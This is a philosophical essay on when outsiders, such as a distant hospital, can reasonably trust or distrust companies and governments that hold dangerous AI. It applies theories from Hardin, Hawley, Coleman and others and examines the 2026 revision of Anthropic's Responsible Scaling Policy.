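Dangerous AI could make a single betrayal far more valuable. A model that can find unknown flaws in most of the world's software might earn its owner steady fees for years from customers who use it for defense. Using it once in secret to take over a rival's systems, or selling it once to an army, might bring in more than all those fees. A company might also betray outsiders by releasing a model before the promised tests, because the first firm to market will win most of the customers.

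AI could also reduce what the steward gets from the relationship. At present a company needs engineers who might resign and customers who might leave. The engineers would have less leverage if the company's own systems did most of the engineering, and the customers would have less if the company could earn its income by using the model instead of selling access. Halving *v* in the example cuts the value of the relationship from 20 to 10, and the steward will then take a bribe it would previously have refused.

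However, a company that expects rapid growth has more to lose from a scandal today. If *v* grows by 4 per cent a year, the relationship in the example is worth about 83, and the company will turn down a gain of 50. A leading AI developer with ambitious plans might therefore be more careful than a firm with a stagnant business. This holds only if the growth depends on other people's continued trust. If the growth comes from owning a system that nobody else can match, the company might expect to keep most of its customers whatever it did.

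The formula also leaves out harm to other people. The steward would make the same decision whether its betrayal caused a day's inconvenience or a thousand deaths, unless the deaths led to a greater loss for the steward. Law and reputation can make it bear some of the harm, but a company cannot lose more than it has. Suppose a safety test costs 1 to run, and skipping it creates a one-in-a-hundred risk of a disaster that would cost other people 10,000. The expected harm to others from skipping the test is 100, so the test is well worth running. But a company whose whole future is worth 20 expects to lose only 0.2 by skipping it, since even a disaster cannot cost it more than 20. It would save money by skipping the test, even though it doesn't want to hurt anyone and cares a great deal about its reputation. Its interests give it far too little reason to be careful, and the threat of customers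 leaving faster would not fix this, because the calculation already assumes that a disaster would cost the company everything.

### Whose interests do stewards encapsulate?

On Hardin's theory, a steward has reason to protect the people whose continued cooperation it values. For a firm, these are mainly its paying customers, investors, staff it would struggle to replace, and governments that could shut it down or buy from it. The hospital is not among them. It may get some protection if the firm's large customers would be appalled by an attack on a hospital, but then its safety depends on what those customers notice and care about.

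The firm's managers may also have shorter horizons than the firm. If a manager plans to leave after four years, and her rewards rise and fall with the firm's, a relationship worth 20 to the firm is worth only about 3.7 to her on the same figures. She might then betray the relationship for a gain of 5, which the firm's long-term owners would want her to refuse. Concern for her later career would restrain her, though less if the betrayal would take years to come out.

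A government needs its citizens to pay taxes and obey laws as well as vote. Levi (2019), in *Trustworthy Government and Legitimating Beliefs*, holds that the trustworthiness of government explains much of the variation in when and why citizens comply with its demands on their resources. A trustworthy government, in her sense, keeps its promises. If Levi is right, governments have a solid interest in deserving trust, since one that breaks its word will find it harder to collect taxes. AI could weaken that interest by making it easier to get compliance without consent, for instance by monitoring everyone's finances so closely that tax evasion becomes nearly impossible.

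Even a government that depends heavily on its citizens has much less reason to care about people abroad. A hospital in an allied country might have some protection, because the ally could object and its cooperation is worth having, but a hospital in a hostile country might be a target. At home, a government can most safely ignore people whose votes don't affect elections and who can't withhold anything it needs.

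An international body's member states appoint its leaders and pay its bills, so it has an interest in satisfying governments, above all the largest contributors. The hospital's interests count if its government speaks up for it. A body set up to hold dangerous AI would probably face less commercial temptation than a firm, because it would have no shareholders and no product to rush to market. Its staff might also expect to work there for decades. The greater danger is that one powerful member would gain so much from controlling the systems that it would take them, or demand privileged access as a condition of staying. The body's officials might be unable to prevent this even if they had every reason to be honest.

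If dangerous AI can do lasting damage, it may harm people not yet born, who can't offer any of these stewards anything. Under Hardin's theory, a steward has no reason to consider them unless people alive now insist on it.

### Can citizens trust a government?

In a passage of his 2002 book that Faulkner quotes, Hardin wrote that trust in government is "conceptually and epistemologically impossible" for most citizens of large modern societies. This is a much stronger conclusion than that some people are left out.

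The conceptual difficulty is that encapsulated interest requires a relationship with the person who trusts, and Hardin observes that nobody can have such relationships with vast numbers of people. A minister wants the voters' support, but that doesn't give her a relationship with each of them, because she can lose any particular voter's support without noticing. She only has to take into account the interests of enough people to win. A citizen who shares those interests benefits by coincidence, and one whose interests are unusual may get nothing.

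One difficulty is that citizens don't know enough about stewards to judge whether to trust them. Hardin argues in *The Street-Level Epistemology of Trust* that people have to decide whom to trust using the knowledge they have, and that this limits how far they can trust. Long, close relationships are one source of such knowledge, but hardly any citizens have them with the officials who run a weapons laboratory, and most could not judge those officials' competence even if they met them.

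Both difficulties also apply to a large AI company. Its managers cannot have a relationship they value with each of the millions of people their models could harm, and few of those people know what the managers' incentives are.

Hardin did accept that experience can give citizens confidence in government. A pensioner can expect her payment on Thursday because it has always come on Thursday, even if she has no opinion about the interests of the people who send it. He also did not find the lack of trust especially alarming. In *Government without trust*, Hardin (2013) suggests that public trust in government may be declining because economic globalisation has reduced government's role, so people need to trust it less. This reasoning would not apply to a government that takes charge of dangerous AI, because people would increasingly depend on it.

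In *Comment on Hardin, 'Government without trust'*, Möllering (2013) grants that trust in government may be overrated but argues that calling it impossible or unnecessary is an overstatement. He also denies that confidence and distrust are simple alternatives to trust. The pensioner's case supports him to some extent. If she gave up a private pension because the government promised her a better one, she did more than notice a pattern in the payments. She took a risk on the government's word, which most people would call trust.

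### Cooperation without trust

If Hardin is right, large societies must manage with much less trust than people suppose. He developed this idea with Cook and Levi in *Cooperation without trust?* (2005). They argue that trust is useful in many kinds of relationship, but that a society can function well without it because people have other ways to secure cooperation that benefits both sides.

The introduction to *Whom Can We Trust?* makes the case that institutions are the best general defence against untrustworthy people, an idea that goes back to David Hume and James Madison. In complex societies, these institutions come mainly from government. By enforcing contracts and protecting people from violence, government lets strangers start with small risks and learn about each other, and it limits the damage if someone proves dishonest. Strangers can therefore cooperate before they trust each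 other, and trust may grow later.

Trust can also do harm. The same introduction describes new immigrants who took shared origin as a sign of trustworthiness and were exploited by members of their own ethnic group. Some had knowingly taken a risk and others had no choice, but some had misjudged people. Hardin, Cook and Levi infer that shared identity supports cooperation only when it comes with the group's norms and penalties. The same may apply to trust in AI stewards from one's own country. A citizen may feel safer with a company that shares her nationality, but this gives her little protection unless the company's home courts or customers would punish it for harming her.

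Hardin and his colleagues want citizens to be sceptical enough to keep officials responsive, but warn that deep and widespread distrust can wreck the institutions that make cooperation possible. They describe a responsive, fair, competent and benevolent state as reliable and even trustworthy. This seems to conflict with the claim that most citizens cannot trust government, but the two are consistent if a state can deserve trust from people who cannot know that it does.

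This solution needs an enforcer that neither party can defy, and AI stewards are troubling partly because they may not face one. Two traders can cooperate without trust because a court can enforce their contract. If the steward is the government, the court is part of the same state. If the steward is a company abroad, the hospital's courts may have no authority over it. And if a company's systems let it break into its regulator's computers, even its own country's courts might struggle to restrain it.

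### When one side holds the power

Power raises a problem for the theory of encapsulated interest itself. The philosopher Lawrence Becker objected that trust based on calculations about other people's interests is just knowledge and power under another name. In *Trust, Distrust, and Power*, Farrell (2004) thinks this oversimplifies, and uses Hardin's example of a man who holds a gun to another's head. The gunman knows that his victim has an overwhelming interest in obeying, but it would be odd to say that he trusts the victim, because he is too certain of what the victim will do for trust to be relevant.

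The hospital is in the position of the person facing the gun. The gunman has no interest in keeping the victim's goodwill, because he can get what he wants without it. In the formula, *v* is zero, so any gain is enough to make betrayal worthwhile. As one party becomes much stronger than the other, it has less to lose if the weaker party walks away, and its reason to encapsulate the weaker party's interests disappears. The weaker party then has good reason to distrust the stronger one, even if the stronger one has done nothing wrong so far.

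The balance of power can also change after people have come to rely on each other. In *Trust, Institutions and Institutional Evolution*, Farrell and Knight (2003) suggest that in industrial districts, where many small firms cooperate closely in production, shifts in power among the firms affect trust and cooperation as well as production. An AI developer could undergo a similar shift within a few years. While it is small and short of money, it needs the support of partners, regulators and the public, and may treat them all with great consideration. Its partners would be unwise to take that as evidence of how it will behave once it no longer needs them.

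Great inequality of power does not always lead to abuse. Parents have great power over their small children, and most use it kindly because they love them. Surgeons usually do not harm patients under anaesthetic, because law, professional standards and conscience restrain them. Inequality removes only the motive to treat the other party well that comes from needing them, so a steward with no other motive is unsafe.

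A strong party can also give up some of its advantage. Cook mentions "hostage posting," a credible commitment studied by game theorists in which one party hands over something valuable that it will lose if it cheats. Suppose the steward in the example, which would gain 50 by cheating, deposits 30 with an independent trustee who will pay it to the victims of any betrayal. The net gain falls to 20, which is no more than the relationship is worth, so the steward has no reason to cheat. This depends on the steward being unable to bribe or overrule the trustee. The steward must also make the deposit while it still needs something from other people, because a company that is already too strong to restrain has no reason to offer one.

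### Faulkner's reply to Hardin

If a steward's interests don't protect outsiders, the remaining hope is that its people will behave well anyway. Citizens who believe that officials are conscientious can predict, without calculating anyone's interests, that the officials will do their jobs properly. Faulkner thinks this is enough for predictive trust.

The philosopher Philip Pettit denied that citizens could have impersonal grounds of this sort. He argued that officials always have significant discretion, however narrowly a law defines their tasks, so nobody can know that the rules will produce the right decision. Faulkner answers that the same uncertainty applies to everyone people trust. Experience is the best evidence people ever have, and Hardin himself accepts that it can justify confidence in government.

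Much of this disagreement is about words, since what Hardin calls confidence based on experience is very close to what Faulkner calls predictive trust. Faulkner's usage seems better, because most people would say that someone who willingly relies on officials, and could be let down by them, trusts them. He also seems right that one can judge whether an office is well run without knowing its officials' private interests. Citizens do this when they notice that inspectors take bribes in one town but not in another.

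But Hardin's worry returns when we ask what the experience is evidence of. Suppose a steward values its relationships at 20 and has resisted thirty temptations worth no more than 10 each. A conscientious steward would have resisted them, but so would a purely selfish one, because it would have lost more than it gained from each betrayal. An observer therefore can't tell from this record which kind of steward it is. When a temptation worth 50 comes along, the selfish steward will take it, surprising the people who relied on its record.

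The best evidence of conscientiousness therefore comes from occasions when good conduct went against the steward's interests, as when an agency admits an error that nobody else would have found. Even this evidence can be deceptive. Cook describes work by Michael Bacharach and Diego Gambetta on what they call the secondary problem of trust, which is whether to trust the signs that someone is trustworthy. A steward that expects one enormous opportunity later might publicly give up several moderate ones first to appear trustworthy.

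Faulkner's reply is also limited because officials are conscientious about the job they have been given, which may not include protecting outsiders. A scrupulous intelligence officer may use a dangerous model against the hospital's country on her government's lawful orders. Her own citizens could trust her to do her duty, but the hospital, which could predict her conduct just as accurately, would have good reason to fear what she would do.

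## Can an organisation be trusted to keep its commitments?

A steward whose own interests do not protect the hospital might still keep its word for another reason. Many philosophers think a person needs a reason beyond self-interest to count as trustworthy at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an employer who treats the women on his staff well because he wants to keep them around to daydream about. He counts as trustworthy on Hardin's theory, because he wants the relationship to last and serves most of their interests, but the women would not consider him trustworthy if they knew why he employed them. Hardin's critics disagree about which motive trustworthiness requires. They also had individual people in mind, and a company may be unable to have the motives they describe.

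### Discretion and goodwill

Annette Baier described trust as leaving something we care about in another person's hands. A trusts B with C, where C might be a child, a secret or a house. B needs some discretion to look after C, because A cannot foresee everything. A childminder uses her discretion well if she takes a feverish child to the doctor and badly if she pierces the child's ears, even if the parents never mentioned either.

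Stewardship involves the same kind of discretion. The hospital needs the AI company to protect its patients, and nobody could list in advance everything this will require. The company has to decide which customers count as vetted, and whether a strange test result is a warning or a fault in the test. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the AI developer's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, the chief executive and one other officer normally decide whether the company's risk assessment is adequate and whether its plans can go ahead. However carefully a company words such rules, much depends on the judgement of a few people. The hospital did not choose these people the way parents choose a childminder, because the company acquired its discretion by building the model.

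Baier thought that we trust people to use their discretion out of goodwill, and that this is why we feel betrayed when they let us down. O'Neill and others object that we often trust strangers without supposing that they wish us well. Goodwill may not be enough either, because a kind person can lack the other values that we count on. The managers of an AI company, for example, might break a promise because they sincerely wish humanity well.

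### Being counted on

In her early work, Karen Jones added a condition to Baier's account: when we trust someone, we expect her to be moved to act by the thought that we are counting on her. Suppose a woman gives her neighbour a lift because she was driving that way anyway. She has been useful, but she is trustworthy in Jones's sense only if his waiting for her would give her a reason to go. Jones later dropped the requirement of goodwill. If goodwill means friendly feeling, it leaves out too many trustworthy people, and if it covers every decent motive, it explains nothing. She still holds that trustworthy people respond to other people's dependence on them.

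An organisation has no thoughts, but its managers can make sure they consider the people who depend on it when they make decisions. They could require anyone who proposes a release to list the people who would suffer if the safety tests were wrong, and assign a colleague to argue on those people's behalf. In Faulkner's example, a licensing officer would be corrupt if he favoured an applicant because the applicant was counting on him. This suggests that managers should consider people's dependence when they write the rules, and that staff should then apply the rules to everyone alike.

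In "The Cunning of Trust", Philip Pettit argues that trust can improve the conduct of people who are not especially virtuous, because most of us want others to think well of us. A woman who openly relies on a colleague shows him that she thinks he is reliable, and he can keep her good opinion only by doing what she relies on him to do. Hardin's plumber wants the family's future business, whereas this colleague wants her good opinion for its own sake and might want it even if they were never going to meet again.

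The managers of AI companies surely want people to admire them, but this does little to protect a hospital that has to depend on their company. Because the hospital has no choice, its dependence doesn't express a good opinion of the managers that they might want to keep. They may care more about the opinions of investors and rival engineers, some of whom admire speed.

People sometimes use Pettit's mechanism deliberately. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes parents who lend a teenager the family car although they suspect he will misuse it, hoping their trust will make him more responsible. A government could treat an AI company this way in small matters, for instance by letting it investigate its own minor faults. It would be reckless to do so with a model that could cause a disaster the first time something went wrong.

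### Making promises with care

Katherine Hawley's account of individual trustworthiness, set out most fully in her book *How to Be Trustworthy*, is based on commitments rather than motives. On her view, trusting someone to do something means believing that she has a commitment to do it and relying on her to meet it. Trustworthy people avoid unfulfilled commitments, which takes caution in making promises as well as effort in keeping them. A colleague who agrees to everything out of kindness but delivers half of it is untrustworthy, even though she intended to do it all.

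This account seems to suit organisations, because they make commitments in contracts and published policies that outsiders can read. But a steward could avoid unfulfilled commitments by promising nothing, and that would not make the hospital any safer. So we also have to ask which commitments a steward owes to the people who depend on it.

Hawley did not extend the account to organisations, because she tentatively held that reliability is enough for them. Part of her reason is that individuals have no general duty to be reliable. Nobody can demand that a neighbour go jogging at the same time every day, so we need the word "trustworthy" to pick out the matters in which the neighbour does owe us reliability. Hawley thought we don't need the word for institutions, because we can require them to be reliable in whatever matters to us.

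Hawley added that this holds at least for public institutions. An AI company is usually private, and most of the people who depend on it cannot require anything of it. She also developed her argument mainly for groups' statements, and thought the answer for their actions might depend on the group's purpose and on whether it is part of the state. Her conclusion is therefore weakest for a private company that makes promises about its future conduct.

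Bennett's *Trusting groups* applies the idea of commitment to organisations. He points out that a corrupt politician may rely on the courts' failings to stay out of prison, but does not trust the courts. Bennett thinks trusting an organisation involves judging its commitments, and its capacity to act on them, favourably. On this view, it doesn't matter whether the organisation can feel guilty.

Hawley's notion of reliability seems sufficient for routine matters, since the hospital can count how often a supplier has delivered on time. But if an AI company has never had to stop work on a profitable model because the safeguards weren't ready, the hospital has no such record to count. It can then only ask what the company has committed itself to do and whether the company could do it, so Bennett's account is more useful here.

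### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of conditional promises. If a model reached a certain level of ability, such as enough skill in biology to help someone make a weapon, Anthropic would introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. It called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level. It described levels 2 and 3 in detail and left level 4 and above largely undefined, intending to fill them in later. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

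Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, ended that general commitment. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The two nearly match for models that could help people with basic scientific training make known chemical or biological weapons, where Anthropic expects to meet its recommended industry standard by itself. The gap is large for models that could take over the work of large research teams. Anthropic recommends that any developer of such a model make a strong argument that not even users backed by a leading state could use it to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans security research, much more thorough monitoring of its own AI development, and published reports with outside review. It writes of its recommendations to the industry that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

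Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable highly capable model, it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case, it will delay until its own precautions are as good as theirs. It admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies. The promises don't cover a close race in which at least one rival is careless, which may be the most likely situation. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, but any company is free to do that, so the clarification gives the hospital nothing to rely on.

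### The company's reasons

In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) says the old policy partly worked. The policy pushed the company to build better filters against requests for help with weapons, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. But Anthropic gives several reasons why the approach could not continue at higher levels.

The thresholds turned out to be unclear. Anthropic's models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing doesn't show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more. The results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that stronger models are available before they end. The company had hoped that crossing a threshold would give it evidence to persuade other developers and governments to act, but it had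 only a weak case.

Anthropic had also hoped that governments would help with the hardest safeguards, and it now describes a political climate that favours competitiveness over safety rules. RAND, a research organisation, has described a security standard meant to stop the most capable state attackers, and considers it currently impossible to achieve. Anthropic says it could have defined levels 4 and 5 to make compliance easy, but that this would have gone against the spirit of the policy.

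Anthropic's argument about competition matters most for trust. It argues that if a careful developer paused while careless ones continued, the careless ones would set the pace, the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research, and the world could end up less safe. Anthropic adds that this situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for.

### Honest correction or broken promise?

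Critics said Anthropic had broken its word. One can defend the company using Hawley's account. If someone discovers she has promised more than she can deliver, the best she can do is say so early. A builder who realises in March that he can't finish a house by June should tell the family in March, so that they can extend their lease. Anthropic announced the change before any pause came due, published its reasons and admitted what had failed. Earlier versions of the policy had also warned that the company might loosen key requirements if other developers did not follow similar ones.

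The old promise may also have encouraged bad judgement. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed one of the policy's thresholds for automating AI research. It added that ruling this out was becoming harder and depended on more subjective assessments than it would like. When the assessment is subjective and crossing a threshold means stopping work, a company has a strong reason to conclude that its model falls short. Without the promise to pause, Anthropic has less reason to understate what its models can do. However, it could also have removed the temptation by letting an outside body decide whether a model had crossed a threshold.

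The case against Anthropic begins in 2023, when the company says it already recognised that some of the later safeguards would probably be difficult or impossible for one company to achieve alone. It hoped that governments would have stepped in by the time it needed those safeguards. So it committed to stopping if certain safeguards weren't ready, while doubting that it could build them by itself. On Hawley's account, that is a failure of caution. Competition is also hard to present as a surprise, because it was already obvious in 2023 that rivals might be willing to press ahead.

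Outsiders needed the promise to pause mainly for the time when pausing would be very hard for the company, since an ordinary concern for reputation might have been enough when pausing was easy. Anthropic withdrew the promise because that time was approaching. Any developer in a close race, even one that cares nothing for safety, can also argue that a careful company must keep going because others will.

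Promises also differ in who may cancel them. The builder who can't finish by June has to ask the family to accept a later date, and they may refuse or demand compensation. Anthropic released itself from its promise. Under its policy, the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body within the company's own governance. A defender can reply that the company made its promise to the public at large, and nobody can release it on the public's behalf. That is fair, but it also means that such a promise was always much weaker than one to a particular person.

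The two views mostly concern different moments. Anthropic was careless when it made its promise in 2023 and fairly honest when it withdrew the promise in 2026. That honesty counts in the company's favour, because it could have kept the promise on paper and quietly judged each new model to be below the threshold, which outsiders would have struggled to notice. But honesty about giving up a safeguard does not replace the safeguard, so the hospital has some reason to believe what Anthropic says about its current practices and much less reason to rely on what it says it will do under pressure in three years.

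### Smaller promises

A company's record on less dramatic commitments helps show whether 2026 was an exception. Anthropic keeps a public log of changes to its policy (Anthropic, 2026). In October 2024 it reported several lapses from the policy's first year. It finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. Some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, so they might have understated what the model could do. In one area, the tests were not explicitly designed to establish the safety margin mentioned in the policy. Anthropic judged the risk minimal in every case.

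Few companies volunteer this much about their own shortcomings, but Anthropic responded partly by changing the rules. It extended the interval between tests from three months to six, because it thought the shorter one led to rushed work, and it replaced the fixed safety margin with a more general requirement. In May 2025, the month it first activated its level 3 safeguards, it also narrowed the security standard, which no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. The company said that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of users getting past a model's restrictions, and that few employees would be capable of stealing the model.

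Each of these changes was public and had a plausible reason. Together they suggest that when Anthropic's rules and its practice differ, the company quite often adjusts the rules. An outsider who reads that the company complies with its current policy will therefore learn more by also comparing that policy with earlier versions.

Anthropic has kept some promises too. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised a sabotage risk report for any later frontier model that was clearly more capable, and it published one for Opus 4.6. In April 2026 it announced that it had met two of the goals in its new safety plan, which it describes as public targets and not hard commitments. The two goals were to launch some ambitious security research projects and to complete an internal report on how long to keep data. These successes are some evidence that Anthropic does what it says it will, but launching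 a project is much easier than making it work. Nearly all of this evidence also comes from Anthropic, so readers can't tell from it whether the company left anything out.

Comparing companies is harder still, because many of their promises are vague. In 2023 several leading developers promised the White House that they would invest in protecting their unreleased models from theft, but it is hard to say how little spending would break that promise. Outside evaluators must also rely heavily on what companies publish, so a company that protects its models well but keeps quiet about it may score no better than one that barely protects them.

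A promise is more useful to the hospital if it is specific, within the company's power to keep, and hard for the company to withdraw alone. Anthropic's old promise to pause was easy for the company to withdraw alone. The hospital should apply the same three tests to newer commitments, including Anthropic's September 2026 pledge to give outside evaluators access much like an employee's and the voluntary White House Accord that six technology companies signed that month.

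A promise that a company can change could be worth more if the company had to give notice. Anthropic commits only to publishing a new version of its policy on or before the day it takes effect, so outsiders might not learn that a safeguard has been removed until that day. The changelog in the July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four revisions after February's. If the company promised not to loosen any safeguard without six months' notice, the hospital would have time to strengthen its defences, and regulators would have time to object. A company that expects to need the freedom to change course overnight should not make that promise, and the hospital could judge from its refusal how much to rely on its other promises.

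## When is it reasonable to distrust a steward?

If an AI company will not promise to give notice before it loosens a safeguard, a hospital has less reason to rely on it. That alone may not be a reason to distrust the company. Distrust is a criticism, so it needs different evidence from a decision not to rely on someone, which can be merely prudent.

### What distrust adds

Hawley (2016), in *Trust, Distrust, and Epistemic Injustice*, separates distrust from not knowing whether to trust. If her neighbour offers to look after her garden, either trust or distrust would make sense, but Hawley may not know enough to choose. If the neighbour keeps promising to turn off her music at midnight and never does, Hawley distrusts her.

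The hospital should probably treat most promises about AI as Hawley treats the gardening offer. The company has made a commitment, and nobody yet knows whether it will keep it. D'Cruz, in *Trust and Distrust*, borrows Hardin's phrase "wait and see" for this attitude.

On Hawley's account, distrusting someone to do something means believing that she has a commitment to do it but not relying on her to meet it. Distrust therefore implies an accusation. The hospital's staff would owe the company an apology if they wrongly accused it of hiding an accident, but not if they wrongly expected the model to be slow.

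D'Cruz doubts that distrust is always about commitment. In his example, a newly qualified lawyer begs a relative to let him handle a difficult court case. The relative may be sure of his commitment but still turn him down. If she also thinks he should know he isn't ready, D'Cruz sees grounds for distrust, since a professional has a duty to know the limits of his skill. A sincere AI company that builds a model it can't contain gives outsiders the same grounds.

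D'Cruz also argues that distrust is harder than trust to confine to one matter. A homeowner who turns down an electrician because he seems not to know his own limits will also worry about any plumbing he does. If she thinks he doesn't care whether the house burns down, she will doubt nearly everything he offers. D'Cruz quotes the philosopher Trudy Govier's list of good grounds for distrust, which includes lying, breaking promises, manipulation, corruption, incompetence and lack of concern for us. A distant hospital's most common reason to distrust the company may be that last one, because the company's managers may never have thought about the hospital.

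### How sure is sure enough?

Hardin pointed out that trust and distrust are asymmetric, because a person who misplaces trust can lose far more than she would have gained by cooperating. The sociologist James Coleman, in *Expansion and Contraction of Trust in Social Systems*, had earlier treated trust as a bet, which gives an exact condition for when trust is worthwhile. In his example, a Norwegian shipowner called a London banker late on a Friday. An Amsterdam shipyard would not release his ship without £200,000 in cash. The banker arranged the payment within minutes, without a contract, because he believed the shipowner was honest and able to repay.

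Let *p* be the probability that the other party is trustworthy, *G* the gain if it is, and *L* the loss if it isn't. Trust pays if the expected gain, *pG*, is greater than the expected loss, (1 − *p*)*L*. Rearranging gives

*p* > *L*/(*G* + *L*).

Coleman gives no figure for the banker's gain. If the shipowner's future business was worth £20,000, the banker needed to be about 91 per cent sure of him.

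If the loss is nine times the gain, trust is worthwhile only when *p*, the chance that the steward is trustworthy, is above 90 per cent. If the loss is 99 times the gain, *p* has to be above 99 per cent. A steward with a 95 per cent chance of being trustworthy is therefore worth relying on in the first case but not the second. Coleman also assumes that the person betting is indifferent to risk, but someone who could never recover from the loss would want to be surer still.

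The threshold can differ between people who depend on the same steward. Hawley observes that comfortable people can be more trusting because they can recover more easily from a mistake, while those with few resources may have to trust because they have no alternative. A large hospital with good backups might lose nine times what it would gain from the company's help if its trust is misplaced, while a small clinic without backups might lose 99 times its gain. If both put *p* at 95 per cent, the hospital should accept the help and the clinic should refuse it.

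This condition is for deciding whether to rely on a steward, not whether to distrust it. It would be strange to call a steward untrustworthy because it has a 5 per cent chance of failing, but a government could sensibly refuse to let that steward hold a catastrophic weapon without accusing it of anything. The hospital can't stop the company from holding the model, but it can still apply the condition to its own choices, such as whether to postpone repairs to its software on the company's word.

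### Compared with whom?

Coleman measures gains and losses against what would have happened without trust. People easily forget this and measure them against the present, as if refusing would leave everything as it is. But suppose the company offers to check the hospital's software with its model, and that if the hospital refuses, criminals will eventually break in. If refusing costs the hospital *A*, then trusting is the better choice when *pG* − (1 − *p*)*L* is greater than −*A*, or

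*p* > (*L* − *A*)/(*G* + *L*).

With *G* = 1, *L* = 99 and *A* = 9, the threshold falls from 99 to 90 per cent, so the hospital should now accept help from a steward it considers 95 per cent likely to be trustworthy. Coleman's original condition gives the same answer if the hospital measures gains and losses relative to refusing, since it then stands to gain 10 or lose 90. If *A* were 99, the threshold would be zero, because a betrayal would be no worse than refusing.

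Much depends on who would otherwise hold the model. Suppose a government must give it to one of two stewards, and that either would bring a gain of 1 if trustworthy and a loss of 99 if not. If the first has an 80 per cent chance of being trustworthy, the government should choose the second at any higher chance, such as 85 per cent. It would have required 99 per cent if it could have locked the model away at no cost. At 85 per cent it still expects to lose 14, against 19 with the first steward, so a government can have good reasons to prefer a steward that is not at all safe.

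AI companies make this kind of comparison when they argue that careless rivals would take the lead if careful firms stopped. If that is right, refusing to trust a careful firm does serious harm. But allowing the careful firm to continue doesn't remove the careless one. If the careless firm will build its model anyway, the danger from it is the same whatever the government decides, so it doesn't affect the comparison. The threshold for the careful firm then returns to 99 per cent. To lower it, the firm would have to show that its presence makes its rival less dangerous, perhaps because its model finds software flaws before the rival's model can exploit them.

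Outsiders also have to ask who is estimating the harm of refusing. *A perceptional view of the Coleman model of trust*, a study of network marketing, describes how recruiters use stories to change what a recruit expects to gain and lose. They present the drawbacks of recruiting friends and family as benefits, until joining looks rational. They also tell themselves similar stories. An AI company's managers could sincerely overestimate the harm of stopping, since they would also lose their jobs.

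### Where the probability could come from

Coleman notes that *p* is often the least known of the three quantities. People can estimate it well if they have a long record of the steward doing the same thing. A steward that fails once in every hundred cases still has a 37 per cent chance of getting through a hundred cases without a failure. Its chance of an unbroken record drops below 5 per cent only after 299 cases. For a steward that fails one time in ten, that chance drops below 5 per cent after 29 cases.

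The hospital could build up such a record for routine matters, like how quickly the company answers reports of security flaws, but not for a temptation the company has never faced. An expert might still offer a figure, but no expert could use the available evidence to tell a steward that is 98 per cent reliable from one that is 99 per cent reliable, and at these stakes the decision depends on that difference.

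Intermediaries can help. Coleman distinguishes an adviser, who loses only credibility if his advice is wrong, from a guarantor, who loses resources. In the shipping case the London bank was a guarantor, since it owed the Amsterdam bank £200,000 whether or not the shipowner paid. An insurer that agreed to cover the hospital's losses from the company's model would be in the same position, and its price would be evidence of the risk. If it charged £2 a year for every £100 of cover, it would presumably put the yearly risk below 2 per cent. No insurer could cover a catastrophe, however, so the hospital lacks this evidence where it needs it most.

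When nobody can measure *p* accurately, it is often easier to reduce *L*. Cutting the possible loss from 99 times the gain to nine times makes a steward whose *p* is 95 per cent acceptable, even if nobody learns more about its character. How much the truster would lose by refusing also matters. A hospital that can repair its own software needs the company's offer less and can insist on better terms.

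### Distrust as a check on power

People who distrust an institution may also improve it. Krishnamurthy's *(White) Tyranny and The Democratic Value of Distrust* bases this claim on Martin Luther King's account of the 1963 campaign against racial segregation in Birmingham, Alabama. She reads King as treating distrust as the confident belief that a person, group or institution will not act as justice requires. King distrusted many white moderates without thinking them malicious. They agreed that segregation was wrong, but he expected fear of reprisals and a preference for order to keep them from acting.

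Birmingham's merchants promised to remove humiliating racial signs from their stores, and Black campaigners halted their demonstrations in return. A few signs came down and went up again, and the rest stayed. King then stopped waiting and organised sit-ins, marches and a boycott. Police turned dogs and fire hoses on children, and television showed it across the country. President Kennedy proposed a civil rights bill that June. Krishnamurthy thinks that if King had gone on trusting the moderates, change would have come much later or not at all. She compares his distrust to the constitutional checks that James Madison designed, which had failed to protect Black citizens.

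She admits that the benefit is contingent, since distrust can also lead to extremism or violence. Matthes (2015), in *On the Democratic Value of Distrust*, thinks this understates the value of distrust. Police brutality also helped bring about reform in Birmingham, so if distrust were valuable only for its effects, it would be valuable in the same way as the brutality. He sees a healthy distrust of elected representatives as part of democracy itself, whether or not it prevents tyranny on a given occasion. He also prefers Hawley's definition, on which a person who distrusts also declines to rely, because someone might believe that an institution is unjust and still rely on it out of apathy.

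Krishnamurthy's definition has two advantages when applied to AI stewards. The hospital's staff can distrust the company by being confident that it will act unjustly, even though the hospital can't avoid depending on it. Outsiders can also distrust a steward that promises nothing, which they could not properly do on Hawley's account. Hawley could answer that commitments can be implicit, and that a company makes one when it builds something that could kill strangers. That seems right, but the company will probably deny having made such a commitment, and the dispute will then be about what it owes people rather than whether it kept its word.

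King thought the new mayor, Albert Boutwell, was gentler than the police commissioner, Bull Connor, but would not act without pressure because he too was committed to segregation. Similarly, an AI steward that replaces an abrasive chief executive with a charming one but keeps the same rules and aims has done little to address people's distrust.

The comparison with Birmingham has limits. The campaigners had leverage, because merchants needed Black customers and the city could hold only so many prisoners. A foreign hospital buys nothing from the company and has no comparable way to put pressure on it. The injustice in Birmingham was also visible every day, while a steward might do nothing visibly wrong before a disaster.

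### Institutions that earn distrust

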